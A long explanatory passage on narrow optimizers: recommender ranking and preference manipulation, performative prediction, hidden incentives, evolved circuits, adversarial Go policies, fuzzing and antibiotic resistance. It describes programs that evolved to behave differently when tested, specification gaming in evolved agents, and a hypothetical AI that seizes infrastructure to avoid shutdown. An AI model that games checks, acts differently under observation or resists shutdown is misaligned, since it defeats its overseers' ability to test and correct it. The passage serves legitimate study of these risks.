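The angry post ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. The photo would rank first only if its affinity were more than 2.2 times as high.

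The predictions are less accurate than the companies' success might suggest. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the figure is a little over 5%. Narayanan argues that the algorithms are much better at predicting what large groups will respond to than what one person will do.

### What Facebook learned about its formula

Facebook said the 2018 change would show people more from friends and family and less from media companies and brands. But according to documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee, the change helped posts that provoked outrage and division reach more people, and by 2019 the company had realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material.

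In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 but kept the weight of a comment high. If a comment still had a weight of 30, the photo in the example would score 0.50 and the angry post 0.97, so the angry post would still rank first. The photo would rank first only if the weight of a comment fell below about 7. Narayanan suspects that the 2020 change backfired too, because starting an argument is a reliable way to get comments, but the leaked documents don't show whether it did.

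Publishers had already learned to exploit the ranker, which is another case of adversarial Goodhart. One former social media producer described posting divisive content to attract comments, a strategy that Narayanan says Fox News used for years.

Facebook also surveyed users about which posts were "bad for the world" and trained a model to recognize such posts. Demoting them worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company used a weaker version. By then the company knew about the harm, even though the ranker had no information about it. Giving the ranker a better model of the world would not have helped much if the company was unwilling to give up engagement.

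Companies usually judge such changes with A/B tests, giving a random group of users the new version and comparing them with everyone else. Long tests can reveal delayed effects. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. However, an A/B test can't measure a harm that also reaches the comparison group. If a new ranker leads politicians to write angrier posts, users with the old ranker see those posts too.

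### Selecting posts and changing people

Discussions of social media often merge two claims: that ranking selects harmful posts because they get engagement, and that ranking changes people so that they become easier to predict. If the second claim is true, a narrow optimizer has learned to manipulate its users without a general model of them.

In his book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that content-selection algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but directly influence billions of people, in a passage quoted in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms That Change Us*. He argued that an algorithm that maximizes clicks does better by changing its users' preferences than by satisfying them. Because people with extreme political views are more predictable, he reasoned, the algorithm learns to make people more extreme. He listed the resurgence of fascism among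 the consequences.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change what its users want but doubts that current ones do. It argues that changing someone's preferences is hard and probably takes many videos, and that any later gain from a more predictable user is likely to be tiny compared with the gain from showing videos the person already wants to click on.

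The objection is even stronger for a myopic ranker, which scores each post only on the response to that post. Making the user more predictable tomorrow can't raise today's score. Such a ranker may show an extreme video because it gets clicks today, and would do so even if watching it had no effect on anyone's opinions. Extreme posts in a feed are therefore not evidence for Russell's explanation.

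Myopic rankers can still harm people by changing them as a side effect. The process that trains or selects the rankers may reward that change even if the rankers' own objective cannot.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The field of *performative prediction* studies models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023) credits Perdomo and colleagues with founding it in 2020, though economists had discussed the problem since the 1950s. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an app that recommends the fastest route. If enough drivers follow the advice, the route becomes congested and the prediction is wrong.

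A feed can work the other way, by making its predictions come true. Suppose a model predicts that someone will click on a political post with probability θ, and the platform shows more politics when θ is higher. Seeing more politics makes the person more interested, so the true probability is

p = 0.2 + 0.5θ.

The company starts with a prediction of 20%. The person then clicks 30% of the time, so the company retrains the model to predict 30%. The click rate rises to 35%, then 37.5%, and settles at 40%, where the prediction is correct. The loop gain is 0.5, which doubles the original rate.

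Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction *performatively stable*. Formally, a stable model θ* has the lowest expected loss on data from D(θ*), the distribution that results from using θ*, so the company has no reason to retrain it again.

The person now clicks on politics twice as often, although no part of the process was designed to cause this. A system that minimized average squared error while accounting for its own influence would behave differently. The stable prediction has an error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the system predicted zero, it would show less politics, the click rate would fall to 20%, and the error would be 0.20. The false prediction would reduce the error by making the person easier to predict. This is the kind of strategy Russell describes, though here it makes the person less political. Ordinary retraining doesn't find it, because each round treats the latest data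 as fixed.

The example also shows why accuracy is a poor test of whether a feed is good for people. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that social events can always be predicted accurately, however much the predictions influence them, but showed that these predictions are often undesirable. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues against looking for a stable point, because all applied machine learning affects what it measures, and recommends continuous involvement by institutions instead.

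### How myopic learners can end up steering

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied whether training can reward a myopic learner for changing its own future data. They call an incentive *hidden* if acting on it would improve performance but the learner behaves as if it were absent. For example, a ranker would score better if its users were more predictable, but a myopic ranker should never learn to make them so because the benefit arrives too late.

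One test is a game that a program plays against its own past choices. In each round it either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A program that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −0.5. A myopic program should still defect, because defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round. Cooperating is like a feed showing a slightly less popular post today because it makes people click more tomorrow.

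Ordinary myopic learners almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this loop, cooperation often spread, especially when the population was large and copying was frequent. Each learner still adjusted itself using only its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate later earned more, so the outer loop copied them.

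A discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learner with this setting kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so it often cooperated just after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defected just after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Its value table didn't separate the effects of the current action from those of the last one, so cooperating could look as good as defecting.

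Krueger and colleagues also simulated a small news site. Showing users an article made them more interested in similar articles, and how much the top article interested them affected how often they came back. Population-based training selected the recommenders that best predicted clicks. These recommenders became accurate sooner than ones trained the ordinary way, but they also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. Among recommenders that were right less than 60% of the time, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so only fairly good predictors exploited their influence on users. The researchers built that influence into the simulation, so the result shows that training can lead recommenders to exploit it but doesn't measure how strong it is in real life.

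They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which repeatedly moves learners between separate copies of the environment. When a learner gives up immediate reward, the later benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favors the sacrifice. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

Real platforms have something like an outer loop, because they run A/B tests on versions of their rankers and keep the ones that perform best. If one version retained users by changing what they liked, a company could select it without knowing why it worked. Russell's claim could plausibly be true of rankers that don't plan for this reason. The selection is much weaker than in the simulations, though. Picking the best of 16 versions supplies only four bits of optimization, although a company can accumulate more by running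 many tests.

### Rankers that look further ahead

The objection about myopia doesn't apply to rankers trained for long-term engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend toward such rankers, with notable work by YouTube and Meta. It compares them with myopic rankers in a simulation where users' preferences could drift over ten rounds. Users with certain preferences chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people toward those preferences.

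The long-term recommender moved users' preferences far from where they started and toward the same point. The myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers then trained recommenders with a penalty for changing people's preferences. The penalty compared the items users chose with what would have suited their initial preferences, and with what would have suited their "natural" preferences, the ones they would have developed if they had seen random items.

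| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its users chose items they would have found worthless at the start. The penalty mostly fixed this. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30%, which a company might not accept.

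A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 10,000 short histories of what simulated users saw and chose. Penalties based on this model worked almost as well. But the researchers had designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledged that real people may change in more complicated ways and that nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation happens in practice.

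A more basic problem with the penalty is that a random feed is an odd standard for how people should change, since they can change their minds for good reasons, such as learning something new. The method also requires a model of how content changes people, which a company could use to change them on purpose.

### What engagement ranking selects

The best evidence that ranking favors hostile posts comes from Twitter. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

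The researchers report differences in units of standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much ratings normally vary. The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed 0.47 SD more anger and 0.24 SD more hostility toward the reader's political opponents. After reading these tweets, participants felt 0.17 SD worse about their opponents.

Overall, people said they wanted to see the ranked feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 SD. But they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets, by 0.18 SD. Reranking the tweets by what people said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, though it did so mostly by removing tweets from the other political side.

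The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and each feed was measured at only one moment. The study may understate the algorithm's influence, because people who tweet may already have learned what the algorithm rewards, which would make the chronological feed angrier too.

A more recent study found a similar pattern on X, formerly Twitter. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the algorithmic and followed-account feeds of 715 users. Participants completed a survey on 19 basic values, and the team scored posts on the same values (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them, apparently because people engage more with things they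 disagree with. Democrats received more of the clashing posts, for reasons that remain unclear (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

Stanford HAI also states that feeds drift further from what users care about as the algorithm gets better at predicting their behavior. That may be true, but testing it would require comparing better and worse predictors, rather than two feeds.

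### Whether feeds change political views

It is easier to show that an algorithm selects hostile posts than to show that those posts change people. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. The change lowered engagement and substantially altered the political content users saw, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization. In a related experiment, the team removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This reduced the political news they saw but did not detectably change their opinions, even though the 2018 formula had heavily rewarded reshares.

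In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues disputed how far the findings apply to ordinary times. They pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced the spread of untrustworthy news in the algorithmic feed, so the experiment may not have compared a chronological feed with the usual algorithm. This seriously limits the findings, but it doesn't show that the usual algorithm would have changed people's views.

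A 2023 experiment on X suggests another reason for the lack of an effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. X already offered both feeds, so they ran the experiment without its cooperation by paying participants to use the assigned one. About three-quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

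Turning the algorithm off changed almost nothing, as on Facebook, but turning it on moved opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. A combined index of views on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. The experiment found no effect on party identification or on how people felt about the two parties.

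The algorithm was about 20% more likely than the chronological feed to show a conservative post, and 3% more likely to show a liberal one. It showed posts from political activists 27% more often and posts from news organizations 58% less often. Among people who switched to it, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

The accounts people follow on an algorithm's suggestion may explain why turning the algorithm off has so little effect. Someone who followed an activist this way still sees that activist's posts in a chronological feed. If this explanation is right, a ranker can have lasting effects through the list of accounts a user follows, whether or not it was selected to have them.

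This explanation is still partly an inference. The researchers did not turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed, and people who had chosen it may differ from the rest in other ways. The conservative direction of the effect may also be specific to X in 2023. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might have different effects, and some of what X promotes may reflect its owner's choices rather than engagement.

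In another independent experiment, published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues altered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their browser extension raised or lowered posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. The extension targeted only hostile posts, which may be why it changed people's feelings when switching between whole feeds did not.

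There is little evidence for the popular claim that YouTube's recommendations lead ordinary viewers down "rabbit holes" to extremism. Milli and colleagues cite studies that found people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were already looking for them. In experiments published in 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues had nearly 9,000 people use a video site that resembled YouTube, with recommendations deliberately tilted toward one side. The recommendations had little effect on opinions, though the exposure was brief.

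Some writing on AI safety treats it as settled that recommender systems radicalize users. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use these systems as an example of a badly specified objective, and state that the algorithms succeed at raising engagement while "radicalizing users". They cite a catalog of AI risks for this claim. Elsewhere they say only that such systems might push people toward extreme content, and cite a 2019 paper that Carroll and colleagues list among simulations with hand-written rules for user behavior.

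The experiments are evidence that engagement ranking selects angrier political posts and that a feed can shift some opinions slightly. None shows that a ranker makes people extreme in order to predict them better, and none measured whether users became more predictable. They also can't rule out large effects on society, because they change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. If ranking has made politicians and publishers more hostile, both groups in an experiment are exposed to that hostility, so comparing them can miss the effect.

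### Myanmar

The most serious allegation against engagement ranking concerns the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In August 2017 Myanmar's military began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. Anti-Rohingya propaganda had circulated for years on Facebook, which was the main source of information for most internet users in the country.

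A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. The mission's chairman had earlier said that social media played a "determining role". But the mission called for an independent investigation of how far posts had led to violence, and did not claim to have measured this itself. Later that year, after commissioning an outside assessment, Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence.

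Much of the propaganda was organized by people who understood their audience very well and used a ranker that had no understanding of that audience. In 2018 Facebook removed pages that appeared to be about entertainment or beauty but were linked to Myanmar's military. UN investigators reported in 2024 that the military had secretly run a network of pages spreading hatred of the Rohingya.

Amnesty International went further in 2022 and concluded that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified the hatred and contributed substantially to the atrocities. That is plausible, given what engagement ranking tends to select. But no public comparison shows how far the same posts would have spread in a chronological feed, so the size of the algorithms' contribution is unknown. Facebook introduced its "meaningful social interactions" formula in January 2018, so it can't have caused the violence of 2017,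 though an earlier engagement ranker was already in use then.

Facebook's failure to moderate posts was a separate cause. The company had very few moderators who could read Burmese, and a chronological feed would not have fixed that.

### Courts and regulators

Recent court cases have focused on whether platforms are addictive. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to the plaintiff, a young woman who said their products had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial, which was a test case for many similar lawsuits.

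US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers focused on product design, including endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. The verdict therefore provides little evidence about which posts a ranker selects or whether it changes people's opinions. In the same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about misleading the public over children's safety on its platforms.

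The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their recommender systems create, and to offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling the user. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing its personalized recommendations, endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. A month earlier, the Commission had widened an investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender system.

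The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Without such access, Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on volunteers to record what X showed them, and only 599 of their 4,965 participants did so at the end of the experiment.

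## Exploits found by evolution and other blind search

A company that tests versions of its ranker and keeps the winners is running a small evolutionary search. Engineers who deliberately use this method start with a set of candidates, often random, and score each by running it. They copy the best scorers with small random changes, score the copies, and repeat the cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

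Evolution and other blind searches find flaws that designers miss because they score what each candidate actually does. An engineer who designs a circuit on paper works from what the parts are supposed to do, so she won't consider a design that relies on something her diagram leaves out. If a candidate scores well because of a stray electrical effect, a software bug or a mistake in the scoring rule, a blind search keeps it.

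### Circuits that depended on their surroundings

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a chip whose connections software can rearrange. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The task is easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. The chip's cells react within nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought it was impossible to do the task without a clock.

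A string of 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of 100 cells. The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored the difference between the circuit's average outputs for the two frequencies. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from high-ranking parents, with an average of 2.7 random changes each.

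The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit had no visible errors. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

The final circuit used only 32 cells. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected that they influenced their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The evolved circuit used the cells as analog components, although the chip's designers had meant them to switch cleanly between 0 and 1.

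The circuit worked perfectly across the 10°C range in which it had evolved. Outside that range, it made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. In the 1996 paper, Thompson also tested a move to another area of the same chip, though popular accounts often say that the circuit worked on only one chip. The best design's score fell by about 7% because it had adapted to the original area, but only 100 more generations were needed to restore perfect performance.

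*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a circuit of ten transistors that would produce a steady 25 kHz oscillation. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so his scoring rule also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise, so that the search could improve on circuits that did not yet oscillate. Half of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, apparently by amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and the waves were steady enough to pass as an oscillation during the two milliseconds of measurement.

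Other circuits relied on laboratory equipment. Some stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them, because it had served as a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because programmers simulate only the effects they consider relevant. Leaving out the other effects keeps a simulated search from using stray radio waves, but the search can still exploit errors in the simulation.

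### Bugs in games and simulations

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs subverted their intentions or exposed bugs they hadn't recognized. In one case, an evolutionary program had to repair a faulty sorting routine. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and the program's version of the routine passed by returning an empty list, which has no items to be out of order.

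In another case, the biologist Charles Ofria was studying short computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

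He then made the test inputs random, like those in the main environment. The programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test by chance and copied themselves quickly afterward. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

These programs had no representation of a test or a reason to evade one, so they weren't cheating as a person who behaved this way would be. Among the fast copiers, only those that happened to stop during the test survived. The collection can't show how common such cases are, because researchers seldom write up runs in which nothing odd happened.

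*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s to train neural networks to play Atari games. Each network had about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. In every round, the method made 798 variants of the current network by adding random noise to those numbers, and each variant played the game. The method then adjusted the network by a weighted average of the changes in the 50 best variants and started the next round from the result.

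In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. One evolved player waited until an enemy was next to it and then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The player lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat this indefinitely instead of finishing the level.

A second player found a bug. It completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game failed to advance, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know why. The exploit was unreliable, and the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 trials with slightly different starting conditions.

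The same method did badly at Seaquest, a submarine game. Most runs produced a player that dived to the bottom and fired left and right until it ran out of oxygen. This strategy scored much better than random play, and small changes rarely improved it. Blind search can miss an obvious improvement, such as coming up for air, if the steps toward it don't raise the score.

### From a text file to a picture

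Partial success matters just as much in *fuzzing*, a way of finding software bugs by feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs. Michal Zalewski, a security researcher, demonstrated this in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). He gave his fuzzer, AFL, a text file containing only the word "hello" and had it send altered copies to a program that reads JPEG images. AFL had no information about the JPEG format.

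The image program rejected the original file because its first two bytes were wrong. A fuzzer that recorded only whether the program accepted each file would have had almost no chance of producing a valid image. But AFL also recorded which parts of the program's code ran on each input. When AFL changed the first byte to the correct value, the program still rejected the file, but took a slightly different path through its code. AFL kept that file, altered it further, and soon found the correct second byte.

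Zalewski's eight-core computer produced its first valid image after about six hours and several hundred million attempts. The image was blank and gray, 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. AFL then used it as a starting point for many others.

Feedback on each step reduces the number of attempts a fuzzer may need. A byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that must find n particular bytes may have to try all 256ⁿ combinations if it gets no feedback until every byte is right. If it gets feedback on each byte, it needs at most 256 × n attempts. For two bytes, the maximum falls from 65,536 attempts to 512. For a 14-byte password, it falls from about 5 × 10³³ to 3,584.

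Zalewski used such a password as an example of what AFL could not find. If the program compares the whole password in a single step, AFL gets the same feedback from a guess with 13 correct bytes as from one with none. Later fuzzers, including AFL's successor, AFL++, can split some of these comparisons into single-byte steps, which lets the search detect partial matches.

According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, the fuzzer keeps inputs that cause new transitions within the program and adds them to a queue without automatically discarding the old ones. It can therefore explore several incompatible features at once, whereas a search for a single high score might get stuck. Gutmann (2016) started AFL with one kind of cryptographic key file and later found it testing the code for a different kind. AFL had turned the file into a PGP keyring with valid syntax and meaningless contents.

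### A weak player that beats a champion

KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human, is a much harder target than the programs fuzzers attack, because it responds to its attacker's moves. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo.

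The adversary looked ahead and used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, so its search wasn't blind. But the adversary was a narrow optimizer and a poor Go player. It beat KataGo, which beats human amateurs, but it lost to amateurs itself.

The team's first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. After the researchers prevented KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

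A second adversary, trained against the patched program, got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before the capture. The adversary also beat the unpatched KataGo in every game when KataGo did not look ahead, and in 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above human level. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72% of games.

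A Go expert on the team learned the trick from game records. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without a computer's help. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The existing adversary soon stopped winning, but with further training it won 47% of games against a version from May 2023. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later versions, along with two others. One was to alternate for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

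| Defense | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries used some form of ring attack. Another adversary used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games. The trick worked less well when KataGo looked further ahead.

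The defenses did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defense when it examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Learning to resist any one known attack took little computing. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. But when they revised their paper in January 2025, none of the defenses they had tested could withstand newly trained adversaries.

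The researchers think the most likely cause is that KataGo learns by playing against itself. It rarely builds the rings used in the attack, so it gets little practice at judging them. Human novices, by contrast, can learn to defend against the attack from a simple explanation.

Patching one weakness and then finding another also happens outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an attacker against a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network on the attacks cut their success rate from 91.2% to 16.2% and nearly eliminated the main weakness, but the attacker then adapted and found a new one. Some attacks don't require training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for a varied collection of game situations in which trained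 players fail.

### Antibiotic resistance

The deadliest exploits of this kind come from natural selection. An antibiotic kills most of the bacteria it reaches, and any that happen to resist it survive and multiply.

Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, made this process visible on a plate 120 cm long and 60 cm wide. They filled it with bands of nutrient jelly with increasing amounts of an antibiotic. In one version, the outer bands had no drug. The next had three times the dose that normally stops the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and each further band had ten times as much as the last, up to 3,000 times that dose in the center.

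The bacteria spread through the drug-free bands and stopped at the first dose they couldn't survive. Then a resistant mutant appeared at the edge, and its descendants spread into the next band until they too had to stop. The bacteria reached the center in 10 days, and samples from there withstood 10,000 times the original dose. Resistance to a second drug rose 100,000-fold in 12 days in another experiment. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* reports a later experiment in which resistance to a third drug, ampicillin, rose more than 400-fold within 9 days.

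When Baym and colleagues put the drug-free band directly next to the strongest dose, the bacteria never adapted. The reason is much the same as for the 14-byte password. *E. coli* miscopies any given letter of its DNA roughly twice in 10 billion cell divisions. A few milliliters of dense culture can hold ten billion bacteria, and when they all divide, about two of the new cells have a change at any given letter. Suppose surviving the strongest dose takes changes at two particular letters. The chance of both happening in the same division is about 4 in 10²⁰, so all ten billion bacteria would have to divide about 2.5 billion times before one such mutant was likely. But if the first change lets a bacterium survive a weaker dose, that mutant can multiply into billions, and the second change soon follows.

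The plate also showed that selection does not plan ahead. Some of the most resistant bacteria arose behind the advancing edge, where less resistant relatives had already used up the food and blocked the way. When the researchers moved some of these trapped mutants ahead of the edge, they grew where the leading bacteria could not. Selection had favored adequately resistant bacteria close to the next band over the better mutants behind them, which a planner would have sent forward.

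Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were attributable to resistance, meaning that these people would have lived if their infections had responded to the drugs. Resistance was associated with 4.71 million deaths, which include everyone who would have lived without the resistant infection. A 2026 commentary, *The Global Impact of Bacterial Antimicrobial Resistance*, still uses these estimates.

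The figures come from statistical models that also cover places with no data. The forecast for 2050 is 1.91 million attributable deaths a year, which is far below a widely quoted 2016 projection of 10 million but still a large increase.

Antibiotic resistance is a fair example of harm from a narrow optimizer. Bacteria have no information about medicine, yet selection has made them resistant to many drugs that chemists and doctors chose using detailed knowledge of bacteria. People make this easier by overusing antibiotics in hospitals and on farms, which gives resistant strains an advantage in more places. Bacteria can also acquire resistance genes from one another, including some much older than modern medicine, so not every case begins with a new mutation.

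Measures that don't depend on predicting the next mutation have been more successful. Deaths from resistance among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021. Naghavi and colleagues credit this largely to preventing infections through measures such as vaccines and clean water. Among people aged 70 and over, deaths rose by more than 80%. The researchers estimate that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, and that new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a major group, would prevent about 11 million.

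### Where software differs from bacteria

Software searches usually involve far fewer trials than bacterial evolution. Thompson's search tested about 250,000 circuits, and Zalewski's fuzzer made several hundred million attempts. Ten billion bacteria can make ten billion new trials every time they divide, which takes as little as 20 minutes in good conditions. More computers can narrow the gap when each trial takes a fraction of a second, as in fuzzing, but they help much less when a trial needs real customers. A company that tests each new ranker for two weeks gets 26 generations a year.

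One advantage of software is that a company can copy a successful program to every server within minutes, while the best bacteria on the plate were stuck behind their relatives.

The biggest difference between bacteria and a trading rule or ranker is that bacteria copy themselves. They need only food and a host, and they spread between people without anyone's approval. Trading rules and rankers spread because people install them and pay for their computers, and an owner can withdraw one if the harm becomes obvious and the owner is willing to lose the revenue. Computer worms also copy themselves, but traditional ones spread largely unchanged. Random changes usually break a program, so worms produce few working variants for selection to act on.

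## Does catastrophe require foresight?

An owner can switch off a trading rule or a ranker, and neither can make a plan to prevent that. This suggests an argument that narrow optimizers can't cause a catastrophe:

1. To do lasting harm on a great scale, a process must continue after people try to stop it.
2. To continue, it must anticipate their attempts.
3. Anticipating them takes a general world model, which a narrow optimizer lacks.

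The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a less strict version of this argument in 2019, in the discussion of his post *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. The post proposed an AI system that would predict the world in detail but have no representation of itself. If someone wanted a cure for cancer, the system would describe the most likely future in which scientists discover one. Byrnes argued that it would not manipulate people or protect itself, because its world model would not connect its outputs with their effects. He soon replaced this proposal with the one in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and later lost enthusiasm for the whole approach.

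That system would have a general world model, so it isn't a narrow optimizer. But commenters pressed Byrnes on which kinds of optimization are dangerous, and his answer covers simpler systems. In what he called Level 1 optimization, a process stumbles on an action that works and then tends to repeat it, as bacteria do. In Level 2 optimization, a system plans, as people do, so it takes such actions more often than chance from the start.

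Byrnes then considered a typical AI disaster story, in which a program meant to maximize a number in memory overwrites it with the largest possible value, then seizes the building and the power grid so that nobody can turn it off. Every step depends on cause and effect in the physical world, and he thought it "astronomically unlikely" that a program without a world model would find those steps by chance. His conclusion was more modest than the three-step argument. He said he had "great respect for bacteria" and claimed only that Level 1 optimization is much easier to keep under control.

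### A program that fills memory with zeros

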